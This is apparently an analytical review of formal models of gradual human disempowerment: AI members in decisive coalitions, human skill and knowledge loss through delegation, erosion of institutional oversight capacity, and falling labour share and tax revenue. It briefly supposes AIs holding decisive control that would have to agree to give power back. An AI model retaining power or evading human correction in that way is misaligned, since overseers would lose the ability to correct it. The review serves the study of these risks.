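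For a committee, these rules imply a dictator. By the rule about overlaps, the members who belong to every decisive coalition are themselves decisive as a group, so there is at least one of them. If Ann and Bob both belonged to every decisive coalition, we could split the committee into Ann on one side and everyone else on the other. One side would have to be decisive, but neither contains both Ann and Bob, which is a contradiction. So only one person belongs to every decisive coalition, and that person is decisive alone.

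Majority rule avoids this outcome because it breaks the rule about overlaps. Members 1, 2 and 3 are decisive together, and so are members 3, 4 and 5, but member 3 alone is not. However, majority preferences can form a cycle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. RAND's *Connecting Arrow's Possibility Theorem with Public Choice Theory* proposes that the decision processes economists observe in politics all break at least one of Arrow's conditions, and so can produce stable decisions without a dictator. Arrow's theorem is therefore no reason to expect societies that use AI to drift towards the end state. It describes which rules satisfy certain conditions at one moment, not how rules change.

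The formal end state is also a poor measure of human influence by itself. A human dictator satisfies it as well as an AI dictator does. So does a five-person committee that requires unanimity, because only the full committee can pass anything. Five independent AIs that decide by majority still have ten minimal coalitions, so they are formally no closer to the end state than five humans. Composition distinguishes the human cases from the AI ones. A more useful warning line would be the loss of the last all-human decisive coalition, which in the table happens with the third AI member.

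### Whether the loss would be permanent

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gave three reasons why people might not recover from the end state: the AIs in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from many decision-making structures would be costly and complex.

None of these reasons follows from the number of coalitions. A human dictator could restore majority voting with one order, and so could an AI that reliably stepped down on request. Whoever could make that request of the AI would arguably have been the decisive coalition all along. Skills and the difficulty of removal can also differ between two institutions with identical voting rules. The RAND model can therefore show who would have to agree to a reversal, but showing that they wouldn't agree, or couldn't carry it out, requires other evidence.

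Gafni studied a purely formal kind of irreversibility by asking which voting rules would survive a vote on replacing them. Members compare how often they would get their way under the current rule and under a proposed replacement, then use the current rule to vote on whether to switch. A rule is self-maintaining if no alternative can win such a vote.

In this model, a five-member committee can vote its way from majority rule to dictatorship. Suppose each member is equally likely to favour or oppose any future proposal, independently of the others. Under majority rule, each member gets their way about 69% of the time. If only three members could vote, those three would get their way 75% of the time and the other two only 50%. The three who would gain form a majority, so they can exclude the other two. Two of the remaining three could then back a rule that lets either of them pass a proposal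 alone. They would gain nothing, because each would still get their way 75% of the time. But if they adopted the rule, either of them could change the rules again with a single vote and become dictator. A dictator always gets their way, and so has no reason to accept another change.

Gafni proves that under these assumptions only dictatorship is self-maintaining, and every other rule can lead to it. The result depends on how members vote when they are indifferent. If indifferent members vote to keep the existing rule, the committee above stops at three voters. Under some other beliefs about future votes, almost any rule of interest can last. The model also assumes that members ignore what a change might lead to later, and that they have no power outside the voting system, so nobody can strike or rebel. It therefore shows that a group can vote itself into a position that it can't vote itself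 out of, but not how often real groups would do so.

Gafni extends the model to include the benefits of making correct decisions together, and compares ruling groups of different sizes. The stable size shrinks as more of the members' gains come from dividing up existing resources. It also shrinks as individual members get better at judging what is right, because pooling many opinions then adds less. Gafni mainly applies the model to blockchain organisations. If this second finding also held in societies where AI improved everyone's judgement, better advice could make rule by a small group more stable.

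### Influence without a vote, and votes without influence

Counting the AI members of a decisive coalition can exaggerate the loss of human influence. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as the voting rule rather than as a voter. The system takes in people's preferences and produces a decision, which can be judged by how well it responds to what they want. In the town whose AI plans the bus routes, no human belongs to the final decisive coalition, but residents who can get the routes changed may have more influence than they had under an inattentive council.

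Bachmann and colleagues describe where the public could have a say in building such a system, from whether to build it at all to which training data and objectives to use. They note that a few people usually make these choices now. An analyst who counts only the AI and the residents would leave out the developers, who may have more influence over the routes than either.

The metrics can also understate the loss, since five humans who approve whatever an AI recommends still form ten all-human minimal coalitions. James Coleman's *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) similarly notes that analysing the power rules give people helps predict behaviour but can't predict it alone.

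Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess such effects when new models come out. A falling override rate could mean that people have stopped checking or that the AI makes fewer mistakes. Measuring how often people catch recommendations that evaluators already know are wrong would distinguish the two.

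## Models of skill and knowledge loss

People need enough skill to tell when a recommendation is wrong. Three models from 2026 describe how people could lose this skill, or the shared knowledge it depends on, as they rely more on AI. Each model has a threshold beyond which the loss reinforces itself or becomes impractical to undo. How credible these thresholds are depends on the assumptions that produce them and how well data support those assumptions.

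### Two equations for skill and delegation

*The enrichment paradox*, by the engineers Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, tracks human capability H and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D. Both run from 0 to 1, and K stands for the AI's own capability on the same scale. If everyone delegates at the average rate, the equations are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

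In the equation for H, people learn at a rate α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves. They learn faster when they have some capability to build on, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small constant ε, set to 0.01, lets someone with no capability start learning again. People forget at a rate β, in proportion to how much they delegate. In the equation for D, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. The last term adds social pressure to delegate when others do.

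When K is below 1, the model has two stable states: full capability with no delegation, and no capability with full delegation. The tipping comes from feedback between capability and delegation. People who delegate more practise less, so AI's advantage over them grows and they delegate still more. If delegation stayed fixed, capability would settle at a single level, which would be lower the more people delegated. Neither of the model's equations contains the squared renewal term that caused the cliff in the toy equation.

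This feedback can't start among fully capable people until K reaches 1. They outperform any AI with a lower K, so a little delegation soon dies out, and social pressure is negligible while almost nobody delegates. The equations therefore lose their independent state only at K = 1. But as K approaches 1, the boundary between the two outcomes moves closer to full capability, so smaller lapses are enough to cross it.

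The threshold of 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation. Average capability ended at 0.594 when K was 0.85, 0.162 when K was 0.90, and 0.045 when K was 0.95.

This early collapse is due partly to chance fluctuations and partly to where the simulated people start. They begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. With the paper's baseline rates (0.05 for α, 0.03 for β, and 0.5 for γ and δ), the boundary at K = 0.85 passes through a capability of about 0.94 and a delegation rate of about 9%. The simulated people start with less capability and more delegation than that, so under the equations they become dependent even without chance fluctuations. People who started at 0.98 and delegated 1% of their tasks would stay independent at the same K. This calculation doesn't reproduce the simulations exactly, because they also limit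 the range of tasks AI can do, a setting that the printed equations leave out. It does show that the 0.85 figure depends partly on where the simulated population started.

Park and colleagues found a threshold value of K, mostly between 0.82 and 0.92, for every combination of settings they tried. But they define the threshold as the point where capability falls most steeply as K rises, and almost any falling curve has such a point.

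The paper's case for irreversibility has a different problem. Its supplement estimates that people who had lost all capability would need about 2,000 time units to recover to 0.5, even with all AI removed. That figure appears to assume that learning stays about as slow as at the start. In the equation, learning speeds up as capability returns, and the recovery takes about 92 units. The paper's own sensitivity analysis gives a recovery time of 78. Falling from 0.8 to 0.05 with everything delegated also takes about 92 units, so recovery without AI is roughly as fast as the loss.

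People in the model stay dependent because they never stop delegating. The dependent state is stable even at K = 0, where the AI can't do anything and social pressure alone keeps everyone delegating everything to it. Real people would presumably notice that the AI was useless, which is a reason to doubt the delegation equation far from the conditions it was written for.

### What the school data support

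Park and colleagues tested the capability equation on 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The scores came from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. They used each country's internet adoption as a measure of delegation, which ranged from 2% in Indonesia in 2003 to 97% in Sweden in 2022. With three parameters shared by all countries, the equation accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.946).

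This doesn't test the tipping point, because it replaces the delegation equation with internet adoption. Without that equation, the model has no feedback to produce a sudden drop.

The R² is also weaker evidence for the equation than it seems. Countries such as Indonesia and Finland score far apart in every wave, so any model that starts each country at its own level will account for most of the variation. Exponential decay fits better, with an R² of 0.961, and a separate straight line for each country fits better still, with 0.981. Park and colleagues prefer their capability equation because they count only three parameters in it, compared with 16 and 30 for the alternatives. It has the lowest, and so best, score on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, at 521 compared with 547 for exponential decay and 541 for the straight lines. But 15 of the exponential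 model's parameters are the countries' starting levels. The capability equation needs these too, and the count of three leaves them out. Including them would add about 69 points to its score and put it last.

Park and colleagues name the pandemic, curriculum reforms, demographic shifts and economic trends as possible causes of lower scores besides rising internet adoption. They reply that the OECD average had already fallen from 500 to 489 between 2003 and 2018, before the pandemic, and that scores fell more steeply in countries with higher internet adoption. They accept that observational data can't establish the cause.

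The fitted data also end before chatbots were common in schools. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that average mathematics scores fell by another 9 points and reading scores by 14, while science scores did not change. By then, 46% of students in OECD countries were using AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows*. Students who used AI to learn and had been taught to judge its output tended to do better than frequent users who had not been taught this. The stable science scores are hard to reconcile with a general loss of skill through delegation to AI, though delegation could differ by subject.

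Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the two stable states or the threshold. The evidence for the rates is also narrow. For each group (students, endoscopists, GPS users and pilots), they fitted one forgetting rate to one measured decline, so a fit was guaranteed. The rates for aviation and PISA fall below the range they tested in the simulations. They expect the threshold to be higher at these rates, which would make those skills more resilient.

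### Reading AI capability from benchmarks

Park and colleagues compare AI with the 0.85 threshold by dividing its benchmark scores by those of human experts, capping each ratio at 1 and averaging the ratios over four tests. The tests cover general knowledge, programming, medical licensing and the bar exam. GPT-3.5 scores 0.57 on this measure and GPT-4 scores 0.86, so AI would have passed the threshold in March 2023. However, GPT-4's bar exam result is disputed, and a lower one could reduce its score to 0.83, below the threshold.

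The equations compare K directly with H, so both must be on the same scale. The benchmarks set experts at 1, but the simulated population starts at 0.8, and the paper has no measurements of ordinary workers on the four tests. Exams also test only part of a job. Park and colleagues therefore treat their values as upper bounds. Because of the cap, the measure can also barely distinguish GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025 and already scored 0.96, from anything better.

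Crossing 0.85 also does not determine when a collapse would happen. The forgetting rates range from 0.047 per study session to 0.002 per month, and a step in the simulation has no fixed length in days or years.

### How much practice would be enough

The model can directly test a policy that requires people to do some of their tasks without AI. The simulations gave these results at K = 0.9.

| Tasks people must do without AI | Final capability |
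|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

A 20% requirement, equivalent to one day in a working week, leaves people with 92% more capability than no requirement, under which capability nearly collapses. Measured against the starting level of 0.8, people lose 62% of their capability with the 20% requirement and 80% with none. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the 20% requirement as preserving the majority of human capability. Only the 40% requirement keeps capability above 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience.

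Unreliable AI has a similar effect because it forces people to practise. When AI was unavailable in a quarter of the steps, final capability rose from 0.127 to 0.346.

People might also use the time they save to learn something else. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. Total capability rose modestly if people put all the time saved on one skill into the other, but only while AI was much weaker at the second. Both skills declined once AI was good at both. This result depends on people having no third skill to move to.

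*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) presents a separate model that also has a boundary between lasting learning and lasting reliance on AI. In it, better AI widens the range of starting points from which people end up with low skill, even though its help seems beneficial for longer. The agreement makes it more plausible that feedback between skill and delegation creates a boundary, but doesn't help locate one, because this model is also deliberately stylised and uncalibrated.

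### Knowledge as a by-product of effort

Someone who learns to solve a problem often produces knowledge that others can use. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model what happens to this shared knowledge when AI gives people less reason to learn.

A good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Effort spent on a particular case also adds a little to general knowledge, as when an engineer fixes a rare bug and posts the solution online. The post mostly benefits other people. This benefit is an externality, which people have no private reason to consider when deciding how much to learn. If AI gives the engineer the fix, the engineer doesn't write the post and others lose the benefit.

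In simplified notation, the model is

Y = Y₀ + λe + A

1/X′ = 1/(X + kNe) + s²

Payoff = aG(X) + bG(X)G(Y) − eᶜ/c

X and Y are the precision of people's general and context-specific knowledge, e is the effort each person puts into learning, and A is the accuracy of the AI's personal advice. X′ is the general knowledge passed on to the next period. It grows with the effort of the N people who pool what they learn, and the term s² accounts for it going out of date as the world changes. G is the probability that a guess is close enough to be useful. Because the payoff multiplies G(X) by G(Y), context-specific knowledge is worthless to someone with no general knowledge.

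People choose the effort at which a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

bG(X)λg(Y) = eᶜ⁻¹

where g is the slope of G. More general knowledge raises the left side and therefore increases effort. More accurate AI raises Y, where further precision is worth less, and therefore reduces effort. Nothing on the left side represents the benefit to others.

### When shared knowledge collapses

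Whether this decline has a tipping point depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The elasticity of effort, which equals 1/(c − 1), is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a complete collapse is a stable state only if the elasticity is above 4.

The number comes from comparing how fast people's effort falls with how fast the effort needed to maintain general knowledge falls. Suppose general knowledge is already very low and falls to a quarter of that. The effort needed to maintain it then falls to about a sixteenth, because there is less to keep up to date. Meanwhile, the reward for effort halves. With an elasticity of 3, people cut their effort to an eighth, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 5, they cut it to a thirty-second, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

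When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge steadily, with no sudden drop. Above 4, the model behaves like the toy equation with the squared term, except that AI accuracy takes the place of pressure. In this case, once accuracy passes a threshold, knowledge collapses whatever its starting level.

An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical and don't estimate the elasticity for any profession. They expect effort to be less elastic where training is compulsory, as in medicine. The critical value also depends on how closely private learning and public knowledge are linked. If the contribution to general knowledge grows with the square root of effort, a stable collapse requires an elasticity above 8.

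Collapse is less likely when more people pool their knowledge, but with sharply diminishing returns. In very large communities, the accuracy at which knowledge collapses grows with the logarithm of community size, so going from a thousand contributors to a million would roughly double that accuracy.

### The best accuracy and how to keep to it

More accurate advice helps each user immediately, though the gains shrink as the advice nears perfection. Losing general knowledge does more harm as that knowledge becomes scarcer. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, under a technical condition on how much people know about their own case beforehand, long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a peak and then falls. The peak can be at zero accuracy, in which case any such advice does harm in the long run. As accuracy rises toward the peak, decisions improve while the general knowledge behind them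 is already declining.

The best accuracy is below the accuracy at which knowledge collapses, but may be close to it. For very large communities, the ratio of the best accuracy to the collapse accuracy approaches 1/c. A stable collapse requires c to be below 1.25, so the best accuracy is then more than 80% of the collapse accuracy. A regulator who overestimated the best accuracy by a quarter could therefore cause the collapse the policy was meant to prevent.

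Under the optimal policy, the regulator first bans AI recommendations temporarily, so that people have to learn for themselves, until general knowledge is safely above the point of no return. It then allows AI again, but permanently adds noise to the recommendations to cap their accuracy at the level that maximizes welfare. The temporary ban is unnecessary if knowledge starts high enough. If knowledge has fallen below the point of no return that applies without AI, even a total ban would not restore it.

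The proof that this policy is optimal counts only average welfare over the very long run, so it ignores any welfare lost during a moratorium, however long the moratorium lasts. The model also leaves out enforcement, even though each user would get better advice from an uncapped system and so would have a reason to look for one. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary, suggests that other ways of reducing individual reliance on AI may also work.

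The same summary cites declining activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and on Wikipedia as suggestive evidence. The model predicts fewer questions at the start of a decline, but the number would also fall if programmers were only asking AI the questions that the site had already answered many times, with no loss to what they collectively know.

### Other sources of general knowledge

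General knowledge collapses to zero in the model only if the effort of ordinary learners is all that replenishes it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Everyone in it belongs to a short-lived cohort of identical learners, whereas real communities include older experts who teach, set standards and correct mistakes. These experts are rewarded for passing knowledge on, and better AI advice for novices doesn't remove that reward. Robbins concludes that even a small group of them would keep replenishing general knowledge, so zero would no longer be a steady state.

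Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same mathematical result when AI itself creates knowledge. A steady inflow of new knowledge replaces the state of zero knowledge with one of low knowledge. AI can create knowledge in games, the search for algorithms and formal proofs, where a program can check the answers.

The trap can persist despite this change. In the toy equation at a pressure of 0.16, a constant inflow of 0.002 raises the collapsed state from 0 to about 0.014 and lowers the point of no return from 0.2 to about 0.18. The trap disappears only when the inflow exceeds about 0.007. Robbins's objection therefore rules out a collapse to zero, but it rules out a lasting drop only if the older experts contribute enough.

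Skill loss also depends on who replaces today's experts, who learned before AI could do the work. Novices who never learn to do it themselves will not become the same kind of expert. Park and colleagues include generational turnover in some of their simulations. If newcomers start at the population's average capability, turnover speeds up the decline because each generation starts lower than the last. If newcomers always start at a capability of 0.5, for instance because schools maintain a standard, the simulated population still becomes dependent on AI, but more slowly.

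The main version of the model also assumes that AI supplies only context-specific advice, which is useless without general knowledge. An AI with both kinds of knowledge could, for example, recommend a treatment that worked even if the doctor understood neither the disease nor the patient. Decisions could then stay good after human knowledge had collapsed, and people would lose influence rather than welfare.

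The kind of threshold can also depend on what the AI does. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. They find that if the AI updates faster than a threshold speed, there is no robust way to weight its training data that improves learning across a broad range of settings. Several local systems trained on nearby or topic-specific data do better than one global system.

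### Institutional capacity and a date for its loss

Only one of the three models gives a threshold in years. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo models institutions that let highly capable AI allocate resources. Their capacity C to contest and modify its recommendations changes each year according to

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

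where D is the share of allocation decisions made without human deliberation, and U is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Delegation in turn rises as capacity falls and as public attention shifts to emotionally charged crises, though the paper doesn't give a formula for this.

Sahoo reports that the loss of capacity becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years without mitigation, and in 25 to 35 years with standard measures such as formal ways to contest AI decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems. A chart in the same paper shows 18 years without mitigation and 25 with it, give or take 3 or 4, and in the sensitivity analysis standard measures add only 5 to 10 years.

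These times depend on the threshold, for which the paper gives no value. If an institution delegated everything and left its capacity unused from the start, the equation would give the following times.

| Capacity left at the threshold | Slow erosion (5% a year) | Baseline (17% a year) | Fast erosion (30% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 20% | 31 years | 9 years | 5 years |
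| 5% | 58 years | 16 years | 8 years |
| Sahoo's reported time | 40–50 years | 15–20 years | 8–12 years |

On these assumptions, the baseline result requires a threshold of 2% to 6% of the original capacity. Less delegation would imply a higher threshold. An institution would lose half its ability to contest decisions in about four years, and might already be in serious trouble by then.

The erosion rates are also uncertain. Sahoo takes them from research on outsourcing, privatisation and unused skills. According to Sahoo, one of the studies found that people's accuracy in correcting AI fell by 10–15% a month. That compounds to a loss of 72–86% over a year, but Sahoo uses the finding to support an annual rate of 10–15%.

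A larger problem is that the equation has no term for regrowth. Capacity can stay constant or fall, but never rise, so any institution that keeps delegating eventually drops below any threshold above zero. Sahoo presents the existence of the threshold, and the failure of standard measures to change the endpoint, as robust across all the rates tested, but both follow from the form of the equation, whatever the rates. The paper also reports that a full redesign of institutions, with protected budgets and compulsory human deliberation, leads to a recovery, but the printed equation can't produce one.

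Sahoo cites US federal spending on prevention, including planning, preparedness and infrastructure research, as evidence that lost capacity doesn't return. By the paper's classification, this spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and did not recover after the financial crisis. The paper also describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of total federal spending. That can't be right, because total federal spending was well over $2 trillion in 2007, so the shares presumably refer only to the spending Sahoo classified. However, a budget can shrink for political reasons without any loss of the ability to rebuild it, and none of this decline involved handing decisions to highly capable AI.

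Critics of the model's healthy starting point argue that institutions and public understanding were deteriorating before people delegated much to AI, so dependence could take hold faster than the model projects. If prevention budgets measure capacity, as Sahoo proposes, American institutions had already lost 39% of theirs by 2024. Starting Sahoo's equation at 61% instead of 100% brings the threshold forward by less than three years at the baseline rate. In the other two models, the lower starting point could decide the outcome, because both can be bistable, meaning they can settle into either of two stable states depending on where they start.

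### What each model would have an observer measure

The models lead to different monitoring programmes, even though all three concern the loss of human abilities.

| Model | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Performance with AI switched off, and the share of tasks people delegate | Unaided skill declines gradually as AI improves, or returns soon after people stop using it |
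| Acemoglu and colleagues | How much people cut their learning when AI advice improves, and how much new knowledge they share | Learning falls only slightly, or teachers, experts and AI keep replenishing general knowledge |
| Sahoo | How often officials successfully challenge AI recommendations, and whether expertise returns after they take decisions back | Institutions rebuild expertise at an acceptable cost |

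In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the danger depends on how strongly learning responds to better AI, as well as on the current level of knowledge. Two professions that know equally much today could therefore face different futures. To judge the danger, an observer would need to compare learning before and after several improvements in AI, ideally in professions with different training requirements.

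Sahoo proposes five indicators: how much more slowly people make decisions than AI does, how long prevention experts stay in their jobs, how well institutions coordinate without AI, how often people challenge AI recommendations, and whether policy drifts towards goals that voters never endorsed. None of these appears in the equation, so even with perfect data on all five, researchers could not tell how close an institution was to the threshold. They would first have to establish how each indicator relates to C, and at what level of C institutions can no longer recover.

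Park and colleagues suggest watching measures of skill for critical slowing down, the slower recovery from small disturbances that can precede some tipping points. In their equations, the slowing begins in how much people delegate to AI. As K approaches 1, people take longer to return to doing their own work after a temporary burst of reliance on AI. Test scores reflect this only indirectly, so someone tracking only exam results could miss the earlier sign.

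## Models of wages, capital and tax revenue

People could keep all their skills and still lose economic influence if machines did the same work for less. Economists track this with the labour share, the fraction of national income that pays for human work. Their models differ on whether it will fall, and on whether a fall would be gradual or sudden. Even among the models with a sudden drop, most lack the feedback that would make it hard to reverse.

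### More machines per worker

Suppose an economy produces output Y from machines K and workers L according to

Y = (0.4K^ρ + 0.6L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ sets how easily machines can replace workers. Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, because the elasticity, 1/(1 − ρ), is the same for any mix of the two. If competition pays workers and machine owners what the last unit of each adds to output, then

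labour share = 0.6/(0.4r^ρ + 0.6)

where r is the number of machines per worker.

| Machines per worker | Labour share if machines substitute easily (ρ = 0.5) | Labour share if they complement workers (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 32% | 94% |
| 100 | 13% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 99.9% |

Lorries and drivers are complements. A driver with a hundred lorries can carry little more than a driver with one, so when lorries are that plentiful, nearly all the income goes to the scarce drivers.

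Neither column contains a threshold. In the first column, each tenfold increase in machines divides the ratio of wages to capital income by about 3.2, whatever the starting point. If the machines disappeared, the labour share would return along the same path, so there is also no hysteresis.

Wages can also rise while the labour share falls. In the first column, as machines per worker increase from 1 to 100, output per worker grows 21-fold and wages grow 4.6-fold. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the labour share in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that lowered it would raise pay. It also warns that such a fall could endanger democratic governments if workers own little of the capital. A society with rising wages, a falling labour share and workers who own little capital would fit the definition of relative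 disempowerment.

The ease of substitution may change as AI improves. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, combine human thinking and AI into one cognitive input, which needs physical machines to act on the world. While AI is a tool that needs people, labour keeps a stable share of income however much AI there is. Once AI can do every essential task alone, labour's share shrinks towards zero and most income goes to the owners of computing hardware and robots, which become the scarcest input.

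### Running out of tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks that differ in how hard they are to automate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform every task people can. Until AGI arrives, machines can do all tasks below a level of difficulty that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Output requires every kind of task, and extra work on one makes up poorly for a shortage of another.

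One of their examples has ten machines per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2. With the wage before any automation set to 1, their equations give the following results.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
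| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Early automation raises wages because people can concentrate on fewer tasks while machines do the rest. The wage peaks when machines can do about 82% of tasks, then falls by about 85% as that share rises another nine percentage points.

The fall ends when the automated share of tasks reaches r/(1 + r), where r is the number of machines per worker. That threshold is 10/11 here, and it would be 99% with a hundred machines per worker. Labour stays scarce below the threshold. Above it, the remaining tasks can't occupy everyone, so some people work on automated tasks and earn what a machine earns.

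In the terms of the toy equation, this is a threshold without a tipping point. For a given stock of machines, the wage depends only on the current extent of automation, so it would recover if people took the tasks back. Wages can recover even without that. In one of the paper's simulations, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but the economy keeps accumulating machines, and by about year 9 people are scarce enough again for wages to grow.

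Whether wages collapse for good depends on how many very hard tasks there are. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, as the finite computing capacity of the brain suggests, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save. If difficulty has no maximum, Korinek and Suh assume a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of ever harder tasks. Wages then collapse if

λg > (A − d − δ)/η

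The left side is the rate of decline in the share of tasks that only people can do, which depends on the growth rate of the frontier, g, and the thinness of the tail, λ. The right side is the long-run growth rate of the capital stock, which depends on productivity A, the rate d at which savers discount the future, depreciation δ, and savers' reluctance η to let their consumption vary over time.

With the paper's illustrative settings, the right side is 18% a year. Faster automation speeds up wage growth when the automation rate is below 9%, and slows it between 9% and 18%. Above 18%, wages fall to what a machine earns and labour's share goes to zero. The paper's business-as-usual scenario has an automation rate of 1%.

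The faster the frontier advances, the thicker the tail must be to protect wages. If the frontier doubles every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, each tenfold advance must leave people at least 30% of the tasks that only they could do before. If it doubles every six months, the pace Korinek and Suh cite for the computing power behind leading AI systems, each tenfold advance must leave them at least 74% of those tasks.

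Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. If production also needs a fixed resource such as minerals, capital can't keep growing, and labour eventually stops being scarce even with a thick tail. When a tenth of income goes to that resource, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years. Societies could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything by reserving enough jobs, such as judge or priest, for people.

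### Whether the last tasks protect workers

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call essential tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output. In their model, making a third of the economy's work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. They suggest that some tasks may need people for decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

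In the model, the long-run split of income between labour and capital depends on the last few percent of tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, labour's share eventually rises to 100%. If machines can do everything by some finite date, it falls to zero. If the fraction that needs people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, labour's share stays near 63%. With automation at its historical pace, economic growth is almost the same in all three cases for 75 years. If machines across the economy improved as fast as computers have, growth would differ between the cases within decades, and full automation would make the model's output infinite before 2060.

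Weak links protect workers as a group better than they protect most individual workers. Korinek and Suh also consider workers with different skills, and find that a shrinking fraction of them could earn ever higher wages while automation devalues the labour of the rest. The labour share could then stay high even as most people lost bargaining power.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less optimistic about the last tasks. He assumes that AI can in principle do all work and that computing power grows without limit. The economy then automates every task that would hold back growth. People may keep other work, such as hospitality or live performance, but nobody would pay them more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Labour's share of income goes to zero because output keeps growing while wages don't keep up.

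Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, because otherwise a group of workers could earn more by producing without AI. He notes that this argument can fail if workers have to compete with AI for other scarce resources, such as land or energy. His result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's example because he compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power at all. In the table above, workers lose all the wage gains that automation had previously given them, but their wage after full automation is also no lower than before any automation.

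In Restrepo's model, if computing power is the limiting factor, firms automate tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If the limiting factor is knowing how to automate a task, firms with spare computing power adopt each breakthrough at once. When AI becomes able to do the last task that a group of workers specialises in, those workers' wage drops immediately.

Employment could give little warning of either. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* counts a job as human-filled while any of its tasks needs a person. If each job has 20 tasks and tasks are automated independently, its formula implies that 88% of jobs still need a person when machines can do 90% of tasks, but only 18% do when machines can do 99%.

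### What replaces taxes on work

Governments that tax capital less than labour lose revenue when income shifts from workers to capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) expresses the loss as the gap between the two tax rates multiplied by the shift in income. With invented rates of 40% on labour and 20% on capital, a shift of 10% of national income costs the government 2% of national income. If labour's share was 60% at first, the economy has to grow by about 7% to restore the lost revenue.

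A government could raise its tax on labour, but only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that such a tax can raise, as a fraction of output:

maximum revenue = s/(1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, a tax on labour can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 18% when it is 20%, and just under 5% when it is 5%. The decline is smooth, but a government with fixed commitments can still reach a point where labour taxes no longer cover them. US taxes of all kinds raise about 25% of output, and a tax on labour could not raise that much by itself once the labour share fell below 29%.

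Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely mainly on consumption taxes at first. They calculate that a rate of about 37.5% could replace all current US taxes. Later, AI systems might use a growing share of resources for purposes that involve no human consumption. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly, at about 4% a year in the paper's simplest case.

Governments could therefore still collect revenue if wages disappeared. However, a consumption tax can make citizens look more important to the state than they are. If people live on benefits and pay 27% of what they spend in tax, the government is only getting back part of its own money, and the net revenue comes from whoever owns the capital.

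*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) calculates a more hopeful threshold, the level of AI capability at which a government can afford a given payment to everyone. The threshold is lower for countries that capture more of the profits from AI. But being able to afford the payment doesn't give a government a reason to make it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore argues for taxing AI use before governments depend on AI revenue and lose their incentive to serve citizens.

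### Income without influence

These models track income and mostly leave out who makes decisions. People can own capital without having a say in how the economy is run. For example, someone whose pension fund holds shares in a thousand AI companies may receive a good income without choosing what any of them does. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, which gives people influence as buyers as well as workers. This influence could also weaken if AI systems chose suppliers and investments for companies and recommended what households should buy.

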